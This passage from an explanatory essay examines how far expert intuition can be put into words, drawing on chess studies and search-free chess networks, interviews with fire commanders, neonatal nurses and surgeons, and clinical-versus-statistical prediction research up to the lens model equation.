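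Garry Kasparov provided another test by playing national teams of four to eight players simultaneously, which left him little time for each board. Gobet and Simon's *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) found that he performed only slightly below his tournament rating. After adding four more matches, Gobet puts Kasparov's median performance at 2682 Elo points, which is still grandmaster level. But the results varied a great deal from match to match, with the middle half spread over about 200 points, and for the strongest player in the world, a small fall in rating can mean a large fall in rank.

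To get an objective measure, Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a computer to find blunders in games between leading grandmasters. They compared rapid games from six years of a tournament in Monaco, played at less than 30 seconds a move, with slow games between the same players, played at about three minutes a move. They generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the computer's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the rapid ones. Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial and took it as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed.

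Gobet replied that the same numbers support the importance of recognition. The players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, or about two extra in every thousand moves. If their skill depended mainly on search, he argued, cutting the number of positions they could examine by a factor of six should have increased their blunders by more.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of positions grows very fast with depth. Suppose a player examines three moves at every step (again an invented figure). Each additional half-move of depth then triples the work, so a player with a sixth of the time loses only

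log 6 / log 3 ≈ 1.6

half-moves of depth, which is less than one move by each side. Even someone who relied entirely on search might blunder only a little more often. Gobet himself says that without a theory that predicts the number of blunders, or figures for weaker players, nobody can tell whether the increase is large.

The blunder counts also depend on the program used. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, ran the same rapid games through a stronger engine and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. They did not recount the slow games, so it is unclear how the stronger engine would affect the comparison. In rapid games from the same tournament between 2002 and 2007, the rate had fallen to 5.84. One of their explanations is that players had adapted to the shorter official time limits introduced in 2000. If so, players blunder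 more in fast games partly because they lack practice at them.

Error rates may also change abruptly when time is very short. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes research in which time pressure made essentially no difference until players had less than ten seconds for a move. That would fit a process in which recognition and a quick check take several seconds and more time adds little, at least in most positions.

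### First moves and second thoughts

Another approach is to let players think for as long as they like and measure whether their moves improve. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave experts and weaker players tactical problems that each had a clear best move. They used a chess program to compare the strength of the move each player first preferred with that of the move he finally chose. Both groups chose significantly better moves after thinking longer, on both easy and hard problems.

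Experts do not simply recognise the right move and then confirm it, although their first moves were already better than those of weaker players. Chassy and colleagues report that first-move quality accounted for 7.8 per cent of the variance in skill and final-move quality for 15.2 per cent. They add that players usually spend a couple of minutes familiarising themselves with the position before proposing a move. The first move may therefore already reflect some search, in which case its quality would overstate what recognition alone can do.

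Calculation helps more in tactical problems with one clear solution than in most positions. Klein and colleagues (1995) asked chess players to think aloud in less specialised positions, and the first moves they mentioned were far better than a random choice among legal moves. A player who must decide quickly can therefore do well by playing the first reasonable move that occurs to her. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), players gave a fast choice, then other candidates, then a best choice, in both tactical and long-term strategic positions. The less skilled players had more trouble with tactics than with strategy, especially under time pressure.

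Recognition can also keep players from finding a better move. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong players a position with a well-known route to checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Many of the players who saw the familiar route missed the shorter one, although players of similar strength found it when a small change to the position had removed the familiar route. The players said they were looking for something better, but eye-tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar route.

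Players may not be able to report even their search accurately. A player can usually name the moves she has calculated, but she may be quite wrong about how widely she has looked, because recognising a pattern has already directed her attention to particular squares.

### The Dreyfus brothers and the rules of chess

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, made the much more radical claim that experts do not follow rules at all. They described five stages from novice to expert. A novice follows explicit rules, such as the point values of the pieces, and depends on them less as she gains experience. An expert sees the whole situation as similar to others she has met and does what has worked before. On this view, an expert who states a rule is describing how a beginner should play, and anyone who followed the rules an interviewer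 pressed her for would play worse than she does.

To support this, the brothers had the international master Julio Kaplan play a slightly weaker master at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own. They concluded that he could not have been analysing, because the sums kept his analytical mind busy.

The demonstration involved one player, Kaplan, and had no proper comparison with games he played without the sums. Adding spoken numbers is also largely verbal, whereas the experiments by Robbins and colleagues suggest that players hold a position in visual and spatial memory and hardly need speech for it. Kaplan may therefore have been able to imagine a few moves ahead while he added. The result still makes it very unlikely that he was talking himself through rules, but few of the brothers' opponents thought that masters do that.

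Simon explained the expert's feeling of just seeing the move as recognition, which someone else can still describe. Gobet turned this idea into a program called SEARCH, which he presents in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997). It combines stored patterns, look-ahead and an imagined board that fades with time. When the program recognises a pattern, it retrieves a move linked to that pattern. It then plays the move on the imagined board, tries to recognise patterns in the new position, and so on. Gobet reports that with 150,000 chunks, a number meant to approximate a grandmaster's, the program generated 23 per cent of its moves from chunks, 62 per cent from templates and 15 per cent from general rules of thumb.

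Recognition happens at every step of the search, so the two are hard to separate even in principle. The program also explains why search depth varies so little with skill. Better patterns let a player see further, but they also let her judge a position sooner, so she doesn't need to look as far. However, Gobet reports only how deep the program searches and where its moves come from. A program can get those statistics right without playing well, so this is weaker evidence than a transfer test would be.

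Some of the disagreement between Simon and the Dreyfus brothers arises because they mean different things by "rule". For the Dreyfus brothers, a rule is something a person could follow deliberately. Simon's rules are if–then pairs that a programmer can write down but the expert never consults. Both sides could be right that a grandmaster follows no rules of the kind the Dreyfus brothers mean. They still disagree about whether she builds up her impression of a position from separate parts.

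Chassy and colleagues, including Gobet, tried to test this. Sixty-three players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, saw each of 56 positions for five seconds. They then rated each position on a seven-point scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. A chess program supplied the correct answers. Candidate masters were wrong by 1.58 points on average and world-class players by 1.17. A player's Elo rating accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in error.

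Five seconds is too short for anyone to go through a manual's list of criteria, such as material, king safety and pawn structure. Even counting 24 pieces at the normal speed of English speech would take longer. But the players' intuitive judgments were not very accurate in absolute terms. The seven answers were correct equally often, so somebody who always answered "equal" would have been wrong by (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 7, or about 1.71 points, on average. Candidate masters barely beat that, and the world-class players' error was only about a third smaller. A few seconds of recognition distinguish the best players from the rest very well, but they can't replace examining the position properly.

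Players made larger errors when there were more pieces on the board (1.50 points against 1.31). Chassy and colleagues take this as evidence against the Dreyfus brothers. They argue that someone who builds an impression from chunks needs more time when there are more chunks, whereas an immediate grasp of the whole should not depend on the number of parts. The Dreyfus brothers could reject that prediction on the grounds that crowded positions resemble past ones less closely or are harder to judge. The results are consistent with all of these explanations.

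### Chess programs that play without searching

Computers offer a cleaner way to remove search, since a programmer can leave it out. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a chess program that is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It estimates how good each legal move is and plays the one it rates highest, without working through the possible replies. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the network has 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and reached a blitz rating of 2895 on the website Lichess.

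That rating came from games against humans. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that the same network scored only 2299 in a tournament against other engines, and calls such programs "master" rather than "grandmaster". Ratings from different pools of players aren't strictly comparable, but humans in a blitz game will miss tactical mistakes that an engine exploits at once.

The network had also learned from search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains that the network was trained on positions evaluated by Stockfish, an engine that searches through enormous numbers of variations. DeepMind had in effect trained the network to predict the result of a long calculation. This shows that a network can store the results of a great deal of search and use them without repeating it, but not that anyone could have obtained those results without searching.

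Most later networks have also learned from search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, improves by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves, a search explores them, and the network then learns to predict which moves the search visited most. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one Leela network, with its search switched off, beat a human player rated above 2100 by five games to nil. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a newer network of 191 million parameters, trained to imitate Leela. The full engine, using this network together with search, finished ahead of fields that included Stockfish, so the strongest programs still search.

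*Beyond Search-Imitation* trains that network further by having it play games without search and learn from whether it wins. Imitating a search is not quite the right training for a player that cannot search, because the moves that a search explores most are not always the best ones for such a player, and its weaker play leads it into different positions. The network still starts with what it learned by imitation, so its initial patterns come from search.

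A network that doesn't search in the usual way may still look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes their method. Jenner and colleagues took puzzles that the network solved and altered each one slightly, for instance by adding a piece, so that the network's answer changed. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square at a time from the altered puzzle into the original and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. The squares that proved unusually important included those where a piece would land later in the correct sequence. A separate statistical test could predict the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, from the activity at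 the square where the first move ended.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended Jenner and colleagues' work and found that Leela's network contains information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. How far ahead the network looked depended heavily on the position. Jenner and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's network may also look ahead, since it resembles Leela's in design and strength, but they did not test this.

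Looking ahead did not always decide the move. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move appeared in the middle layers but was gone by the last one, even though the signs of look-ahead remained. The lost moves were often sacrifices, and the later layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to counter this shift, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles in which it had lost the right move. As with Bilalić's players, something learned from ordinary positions blocked an unusual solution, but this similarity does not show that the two work in the same way.

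DeepMind's network also plays much worse from unfamiliar starting positions. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, while the rules of play stay almost the same. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the network's strength falls from about 2750 Elo in normal chess to a level closer to an amateur's in Chess960. Search would work equally well from any starting order, so a loss this large suggests that the network relies heavily on patterns from ordinary games.

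These networks show that strong chess doesn't require going through variations one by one when choosing a move. They are much weaker evidence about how people choose. A master has seen far fewer positions than the network, and she has learned partly from her own analysis and from books that give reasons for moves. De Groot's grandmasters mentioned 35 moves on average before they chose one, and Moxley's experts chose better moves because they kept thinking. The networks also don't put their knowledge into words. Anyone with a copy of the 270-million-parameter network can run it, but nobody can learn chess by reading the parameters. Researchers who wanted to teach grandmasters something from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, first had to extract individual concepts from it.

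## Interviews with firefighters, nurses and surgeons

Fire commanders can't describe their thoughts while fighting a fire, as chess players can during a game, so researchers usually have to ask them afterwards how they made their decisions. Researchers do this with *cognitive task analysis*, a family of structured interview and observation methods for identifying the cues and decisions behind skilled work.

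This line of research began with *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco expected that fire commanders would be too rushed to weigh many options and would compare only two, which they thought was a radical hypothesis. But the commanders said that most of the time they had considered only one.

### Going back over a difficult fire

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers who had 12 to 37 years of experience, with an average of 23. Each officer described at least one incident that had tested him as a commander. The interviews covered 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Most had happened within the past year, but one officer described an incident from more than 25 years earlier.

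Each interview lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story in his own way, which helped him to see the interviewer as a listener rather than an interrogator. They then went through it again to build a timeline of what had happened and what the officer could see and knew at each point. For each decision, the interviewer asked what he was trying to achieve, how far he trusted his information, what else he had considered and how long he had taken. The interviewer also asked how a less experienced officer might have behaved. This question is useful because someone who can't explain what he did right may still find it easy to say what a beginner would get wrong.

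Klein and others developed this procedure into the *critical decision method*, in which the interviewer and the expert go through one difficult past incident, decision by decision. It is a variant of the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954. Researchers have used the critical decision method with tank platoon leaders, paramedics, engineers and computer programmers.

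Klein and colleagues then divided the firefighters' stories into 156 decision points, about five per incident, where the commander could have done something else. They call this part of the analysis "largely inferential", because the officers rarely thought they had made a decision. If an officer couldn't name any alternatives, the interviewers asked which ones a novice might be foolish enough to consider, and sometimes they had to suggest some themselves. Another member of the team criticised each analysis, and the two lead researchers questioned it again, but nobody formally measured whether two people would code the same interview in the same way.

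### One option at a time

An oil fire at a pumping station was so unlike the other incidents that Klein and colleagues reported its figures separately.

| How commanders handled the decision, as coded by Klein and colleagues | All 156 decisions | Without the pumping station (134) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a typical case and acted on it | 127 (81%) | 117 (87%) |
| Compared two or more options | 18 (12%) | 10 (7%) |
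| Worked out a new option | 11 (7%) | 7 (5%) |

These counts are from their results, but in their discussion they give the number of comparisons as 16. The officers estimated that they made 78 per cent of the decisions in less than a minute.

Eight of the 18 comparisons come from the pumping station, where one of the huge tanks had ruptured in the middle of winter and sent up flames more than 50 feet high. The local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. They argued for two days over what to do and spent the third only planning. One chief said of this time that "our heads were like stone". They then brought in consultants who had fought fires of this size and saw at once what to do.

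This fits the idea that commanders compare options when they have no stored patterns to go by. But several fire departments were making these decisions together, and some of the comparing may have come from working as a group, since people who have to agree on a plan must state their options aloud.

The 81 per cent figure is also weaker evidence for recognition than it appears. Nobody can observe a commander matching a fire to a typical case, so Klein and colleagues inferred a match, mostly when an officer said he had known what to do and had not thought of any alternative. A commander who relied on compressed reasoning might have given much the same answer. The interviews are better evidence that commanders seldom weigh options against each other.

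Klein and colleagues also expected commanders to make many comparisons with particular past fires, but they found only three, none of which used a whole fire as a model. In one, a commander saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Klein and colleagues think experienced officers have attended so many similar fires that the memories have merged into a general picture.

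They also looked for rules simple enough for a complete novice to follow safely, and found none. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is sound advice and has the if–then form of Simon's productions, but nearly all the expertise lies in knowing when a roof is about to collapse.

### A spongy roof and some hot tanks

In one incident, a commander revised his view of a fire cue by cue. On a Sunday evening, Captain H was the first officer to reach a two-storey brick factory with a fire at the front. Nothing suggested it would be hard to control. Smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds of water reaching the heart of a fire. This smoke did not, so he concluded that the fire was burning farther inside.

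After a more senior officer took command, Captain H joined his crew on the roof. He called to his driver, whose answer sounded oddly far away, and then saw that the front of the building hid a large single-storey section. A crewman reported that the roof there felt spongy and that fire came out of every hole he made in it. Captain H checked both for himself. The flames shot up like water from a hose, so he reasoned that something other than wood or paper must be burning below. He suspected plastics, although he couldn't see the black smoke they usually give off.

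Captain H took his men off that part of the roof and radioed the chief, who gave only a routine acknowledgement. The two had seldom worked together, and Captain H worried that the chief had not understood or believed him, so he climbed down and repeated the report in person. The chief then called for more crews, 20 minutes after the original alarm. The building did have plastics inside, and the firefighters needed another eight to ten hours to contain the fire.

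Much of this sounds like reasoning. Captain H could give the cue, what he concluded from it and often the link between them, and a recruit could learn the point about white smoke from a single sentence. But according to Klein and colleagues, every roof can feel spongy to an inexperienced firefighter, and there is no way to describe how a truly spongy one feels. People learn the difference by walking on both kinds. An interviewer can therefore get the right word for a cue but nothing that would help a beginner recognise it.

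A chief who fought a fire at a chemical plant gave a similar mixture of answers. He had to cool some storage tanks with water before he could use foam on the fire, because water makes the foam useless. About how he knew the tanks were cool enough, he said, "I couldn't tell you how to judge it", and compared it to knowing when food is done. But he also said that he looked for heat waves coming off the tanks, checked whether the metal was still swollen, and listened to the water hitting the sides. He could also put his hand on the larger tanks. This list is much more informative than his first answer, but it leaves out how much swelling is too much and what to do when one sign suggests waiting and another suggests going ahead.

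### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues used these interviews to build the recognition-primed decision model, their account of how commanders decide. In this model, a commander first recognises the situation as typical of a kind he knows, based on what he can perceive, what seems to be causing the situation and what he needs to achieve.

Once an expert recognises a situation, he knows which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do about it. The usual actions come to mind in order, the most typical first. In a routine case he takes the first one. If he has doubts and enough time, he imagines carrying it out, and if he foresees a problem he tries to fix it. He moves on to the next action only if he can't fix the problem.

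The officer also uses these expectations to notice when he has misread the scene. At three of the decision points, an officer changed his plan because the fire was not behaving as that kind of fire should. Klein later added a separate step to the model, in which a decision maker who doesn't immediately recognise the situation works out what is going on.

The lieutenant in charge at a car accident described how he had imagined a rescue before ordering it. The doors had jammed, the driver was unconscious, and other firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutter that crews normally use to prise a car open. The lieutenant saw that the roof posts had broken and wondered whether he could lift the man out through the top. He pictured the angle of the lift, how he would turn the driver and where he would support his back. He went through this at least twice, found nothing wrong and gave the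 order. The rescue worked, although his crew had to free the driver's legs from under the dashboard during the lift.

In a rescue on a highway overpass, the officer in charge had to secure a woman before she fell. She lay face down and barely conscious across the metal supports of a road sign. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastened from the front, and turning her over would have endangered her and his crew. The usual alternative, a strap, had the same problem. He tried to think of another way to use the strap but found none simple enough to explain to his men. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens easily from behind. He went through all this in less than a minute, without comparing any two options.

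The belt was too big for her, and she slid through it into the arms of firefighters on a ladder just below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope around her wrists, which Klein and colleagues consider a better and very simple solution. Rope had not come to mind because fire crews no longer thought of it as a main rescue tool.

Simon had argued that people settle for an option that is good enough, which he called *satisficing*. Klein and colleagues add that an expert's first idea is often good enough because it comes from experience with similar cases. They also point out that a commander who works this way always has an action ready, whereas one who lists and scores several options has none until he finishes. But an expert who considers one familiar option at a time can easily miss a better one, just as Bilalić's chess players missed the shorter checkmate.

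Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have found the same pattern among system designers, military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations. Officers can describe an imagined rescue in detail, as chess players can describe their search, but they can say less about how they recognised the situation.

### Nurses who notice infection early

The best-known attempt to recover cues that experts could not name took place in a neonatal intensive care unit, a ward for newborn babies who are premature or seriously ill. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses there who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein report that the nurses at first could not say how they knew, but described a range of cues and patterns when the researchers asked them about particular babies. Some of these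 had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

These last two findings suggest that the nurses were not just repeating their training, as the firefighter who denied making decisions may have been. The nurses could not have found the unpublished cues in a textbook, and anyone guessing from general medical knowledge would have got the reversed ones wrong. They must have learned both kinds of cue from babies they had cared for or from colleagues. Crandall and another researcher, Gamblian, later confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital.

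The nurses' first and later answers clearly illustrate the difference between unprompted and elicited reports. They don't show how much of the improvement came from this particular method, since anybody who spends an hour or two going over a case will probably remember more than in the first minute. A proper comparison would give other nurses the same time with an interviewer who had no special technique.

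A similar study, Militello's *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), gives more detail about what such interviews produce. Militello interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones, from three hospitals, about necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel infection in newborns. The interviewers first asked each nurse for a case where she had rightly suspected the disease, then for one where she had suspected it wrongly and one where she had missed it. Asking about mistakes improves the method, because a cue that was also present in the false alarms can't help much in identifying the disease.

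Militello divided the cases into 117 stages, each beginning when the nurse changed her mind about the baby's condition. Two people separately coded a sample of 24 stages, a kind of check that the fireground study lacked. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.81 on which cues the nurse had used and 0.82 on how worried she was, but only 0.50 on what she did.

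The nursing textbooks of the time mostly listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late ones. Militello turned the interviews into three rules. If a baby has one or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, a nurse should begin to suspect the disease and watch for more signs. If the baby has two or more of these with signs of infection, the nurse should call a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, needs immediate attention.

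No single early cue was enough to judge a baby's condition. The nurses mentioned a swelling belly in 29 per cent of the stages at which they were least worried and in 19 per cent of those at which they were most worried. They looked for combinations of cues and asked whether something else about the baby could explain them. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review of studies that used the method, similarly reports that nurses look for patterns of subtle cues over time and keep comparing a patient's present state with the previous one.

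The three rules would fit on a card, which seems to give some support to the view that experts' reasons can be written down. But one of the infection signs on Militello's list is the "look of the baby", and anyone using the card would need to know what a sick baby looks like. That knowledge may be a large part of what an experienced nurse has learned.

Militello was also surprised to find few differences between the experienced nurses and the others. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn these strategies. The interviews may instead have recovered what everybody on the ward already told each other and missed what made the best nurses better. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the second group had only five nurses.

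### Whether the cues predict infection

A cue that a nurse did use can still be a poor guide to which babies are ill. The abstract of a grant proposal behind the work with Crandall's nurses, listed in the Grantome database, describes a plan to summarise the interviews in a "Nursing Decision Profile" and have experienced and novice nurses evaluate its validity and usefulness. Their approval would show that the cues made sense to other nurses, but testing whether the cues predicted infection would require the babies' medical records.

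Doctors act on many signs of this kind. *Which Biomarkers Reveal Neonatal Sepsis?* lists the signs that led doctors at Yale-New Haven Hospital to test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They include more frequent pauses in breathing, a slow heartbeat, pallor, lethargy and an unstable temperature, most of which resemble infection signs on Militello's list.

These signs don't distinguish infected babies from uninfected ones very well. *Efficacy of bacterial ribosomal RNA-targeted reverse transcription-quantitative PCR for detecting neonatal sepsis*, a study of babies admitted in 2009, reports that the criteria researchers had tried missed many infected babies and wrongly flagged many others, so doctors had no accepted set. *Clinical Risk Factors for Early-Onset Sepsis in Neonates* cites studies in which only about 9 per cent of blood cultures from babies with suspected sepsis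 confirmed an infection, and another in which 30 to 40 per cent did.

Signs with low figures like these can still be useful. In an invented example, 20 babies in 1,000 have an infection, and a certain sign appears in 80 per cent of the infected babies and 10 per cent of the rest. That is 16 infected babies and 98 others, so only 14 per cent of the babies with the sign are infected. The sign raises the chance of infection from 2 per cent to 14 per cent, but a nurse who acts on it will be wrong about six times out of seven. She may be right to act anyway, because a missed infection can kill. But measuring how good the nurses' intuition is requires counting their false alarms as well as the cases they caught.

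Researchers who studied "sepsis huddles", team meetings about babies who may be infected, found that the signs that had prompted a huddle did not predict whether the baby had an infection. But the more ill the staff thought a baby was, the more likely it was to have one, even after the researchers allowed for how premature it was and how much intensive care it was receiving.

This would be expected if the staff's overall impression contained more information than the list of signs. They may have combined the signs in a way the list did not capture, or noticed something that was not on it. But the study was a hard test of the signs, because every baby in it had already worried somebody enough to call a huddle, so the signs were common among the uninfected babies too. The signs might do much better at separating these babies from the rest of the ward.

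### What surgeons leave out

Researchers can count what surgeons omit when they explain a procedure, because its steps can be listed. Clark and colleagues (2012) and Sullivan and colleagues (2014) compared what surgeons said when they described or taught a procedure with a fuller list from structured interviews. The surgeons left out a large share of the steps, including many of the decisions. Structured questioning recovered some of what they had omitted.

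A surgeon explaining an operation may skip a step because he assumes that any trainee knows it. This step is not tacit knowledge, since he could state it at once if asked. Such omissions matter a great deal for teaching, but they are not evidence against the view that experts can put their skill into words.

The omission rate also depends on how researchers compile the full list. If, for example, three surgeons each named 12 steps and their combined list had 20, each would have "omitted" 40 per cent of the procedure, although some of the missing steps might be ones that surgeon never performs. But if no surgeon can report a step, even with help, it won't be on the list, and researchers can't count it as missing. The omission rates therefore measure only how much more surgeons can say with help.

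### Doubts about the method

All these interviews depend on memory, and people partly reconstruct an event each time they recall it. An officer who knows that the floor collapsed may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. Klein and colleagues reply that people remember unusual events at work more accurately and completely than routine ones. They also had officers go over an incident from different points in time, a technique that helps eyewitnesses give accurate testimony.

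These are sensible precautions, but details can still change between tellings. The 1988 report contains a captain's story, then ten years old, that looks like the original of Klein's story about the fire lieutenant and the hidden basement. In the main text, the captain orders his crew out and the floor collapses within a minute. In the appendix, he stays behind because he thinks a man is missing, and jumps out of a window when the floor gives way. The main cues appear in both versions, so the shorter one in the main text may just be a summary. But a reader who saw only that version would picture a much more orderly escape.

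Interviewers may also lead people towards the answers they want. Klein and colleagues pressed the officers for signs that they had compared options, but the officers insisted that they had not considered any alternatives. Officers who wanted to please the interviewers would have reported more comparisons. This is good evidence that the interviewers didn't lead the officers' answers about options, but it doesn't extend to their answers about cues, because an officer who is repeatedly asked what he noticed has good reason to name something.

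It is also hard to decide who counts as an expert. Chess players have ratings, but Militello relied on nurse managers to nominate her experienced group, and Klein and colleagues chose officers with long experience and high rank. Klein and colleagues say they were not concerned with whether the officers' decisions were correct. Kahneman and Klein defend relying on colleagues' opinions, provided that there is a consensus and some evidence that it reflects real success. If firefighters agree that a fire would have spread less under a different captain, they are judging him partly by results. Such judgments are probably good enough to tell a skilled commander from a mediocre one, but they can't show that any particular cue a commander mentions is a good one, because even an excellent commander may hold some mistaken beliefs about fires.

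The hardest objection to answer is that an expert may sincerely name a plausible cue that played no part in the judgement. Laboratory experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had shown that people can be wrong about what influenced them. Klein and colleagues reply that those experiments encouraged people to speculate about their motives, whereas they themselves asked officers what they had seen, heard and thought at a particular moment and never simply asked why. That difference is real, but their interview guide also included questions about how the officer selected an option and what rule he was following, which comes close to asking why.

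Riley's interviewers also asked about specific moments, and only the radar recording showed that his answer was wrong. There is no such record of a house fire to check a firefighter's account against, though a hospital chart might sometimes be used to check a nurse's.

The researchers claim less for these interviews than people who retell the stories often do. Klein and colleagues describe the officers' accounts as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. Kahneman and Klein agree that experts can't be expected to explain accurately why they decided as they did, and regard the interviews as a basis for inference. Researchers could test such a hypothesis by, for example, showing nurses cases that differ only in the baby's colour and checking whether the nurses' judgements change.

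## How accurate expert judgement is, and when it can be trusted

A stock picker can answer an interviewer's questions as readily as a fire commander can. He may describe what he looks for in a company's accounts and how a promising share feels to him. But if his picks do no better than chance, his answers explain only why he chose those shares, and he has no skill to put into words.

The transfer test has the same problem. It measures the share of an expert's advantage over a beginner that a list of cues can convey. If both get 25 cases right out of 50, the expert has no advantage, and calculating the share would mean dividing by zero. So researchers need to know how accurate an expert is before they ask what that accuracy depends on.

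### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of about 20 studies that compared human forecasts with statistical ones. Most of the forecasters were clinical psychologists, and they predicted outcomes such as students' success or patients' violence. Kahneman and Klein report that the statistical forecasts were more accurate in almost every case, although the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had.

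The usual formula is a linear model, which multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* gives the example of using students' test scores, grades and letters of recommendation to predict how professors will rate them as new PhDs. A statistician calculates the weights from the records of past students, while an admissions officer reads the file and forms an impression.

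In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues brought together 136 comparisons of this kind, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 and the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The clinicians rarely beat the formulas, but they did at least as well in more than half of the comparisons.

Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding that people are simply bad at judgement. The tasks were mostly noisy, the formulas were often wrong too, and no study found clinicians missing a cue that was both strong and simple. When such a cue exists, people with enough practice and quick feedback usually find it. Formulas do better when the cues are weak, because a statistician can detect a slight relationship in a large set of records and the formula then applies it consistently. Formulas also do better in tasks so predictable that people fail only when their attention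 lapses, such as running the automatic trains at an airport.

Experts can assess the individual features of a case well and still judge the case as a whole poorly. *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (Luchins, 2012) describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They coded particular features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula using the pathologists' own codings predicted survival. In this case, the pathologists had already made their useful knowledge explicit in the codings, and their overall impressions added nothing to it.

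### A formula built from the judge

A statistician can build a formula like Einhorn's only if somebody has recorded how earlier cases turned out. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, considers a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who has to judge callers' risk of suicide over the telephone, and who only occasionally learns what happened to them. Goldberg wanted to know whether anyone could improve this psychologist's forecasts without collecting any outcomes.

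Goldberg wanted to remove the psychologist's inconsistency. People get tired, bored or distracted, and give different verdicts on identical cases. He proposed fitting a linear formula to the judge's own past verdicts. The formula keeps the weight the judge usually gives each piece of information and drops the day-to-day variation. Psychologists call this formula a model of the judge, and call using it in place of the judge "bootstrapping".

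Goldberg tried this on data that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, which served as the right answer.

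Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of the whole profile distinguished the two groups. If they were right, a formula that only added up separate scores should have done badly, and people who remembered many profiles should have done well.

For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula from the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the diagnoses. When he checked both against the diagnoses, the formula was more accurate than the clinician for 25 of the 29 clinicians. The formulas were still more accurate in 72 per cent of comparisons when he built them from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, so testing them on the same patients he used to build them does not explain their advantage.

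The gain was small, however. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31. (A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.) A short formula that added three of the scale scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 clinicians.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians gave a correlation of 0.35, slightly higher than the 0.33 from a model of this average. Averaging cancels out most of each person's inconsistency, and what remains may include something valid that the clinicians shared and the model did not capture. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it hints that the clinicians' belief in patterns was not entirely wrong.

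### The lens model equation

Goldberg worked out when a model will beat its judge by using the *lens model*, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It compares how a set of cues predicts an outcome with how the same cues predict a person's judgement of that outcome. In the form that Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, the equation is

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

Every term is a correlation:

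- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the actual outcomes.
- R_e is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes from the cues. The e stands for environment.
- R_s is how well the best linear formula predicts the judge's own judgements from the cues. The s stands for subject.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. It is high if the judge weights the cues much as she should.
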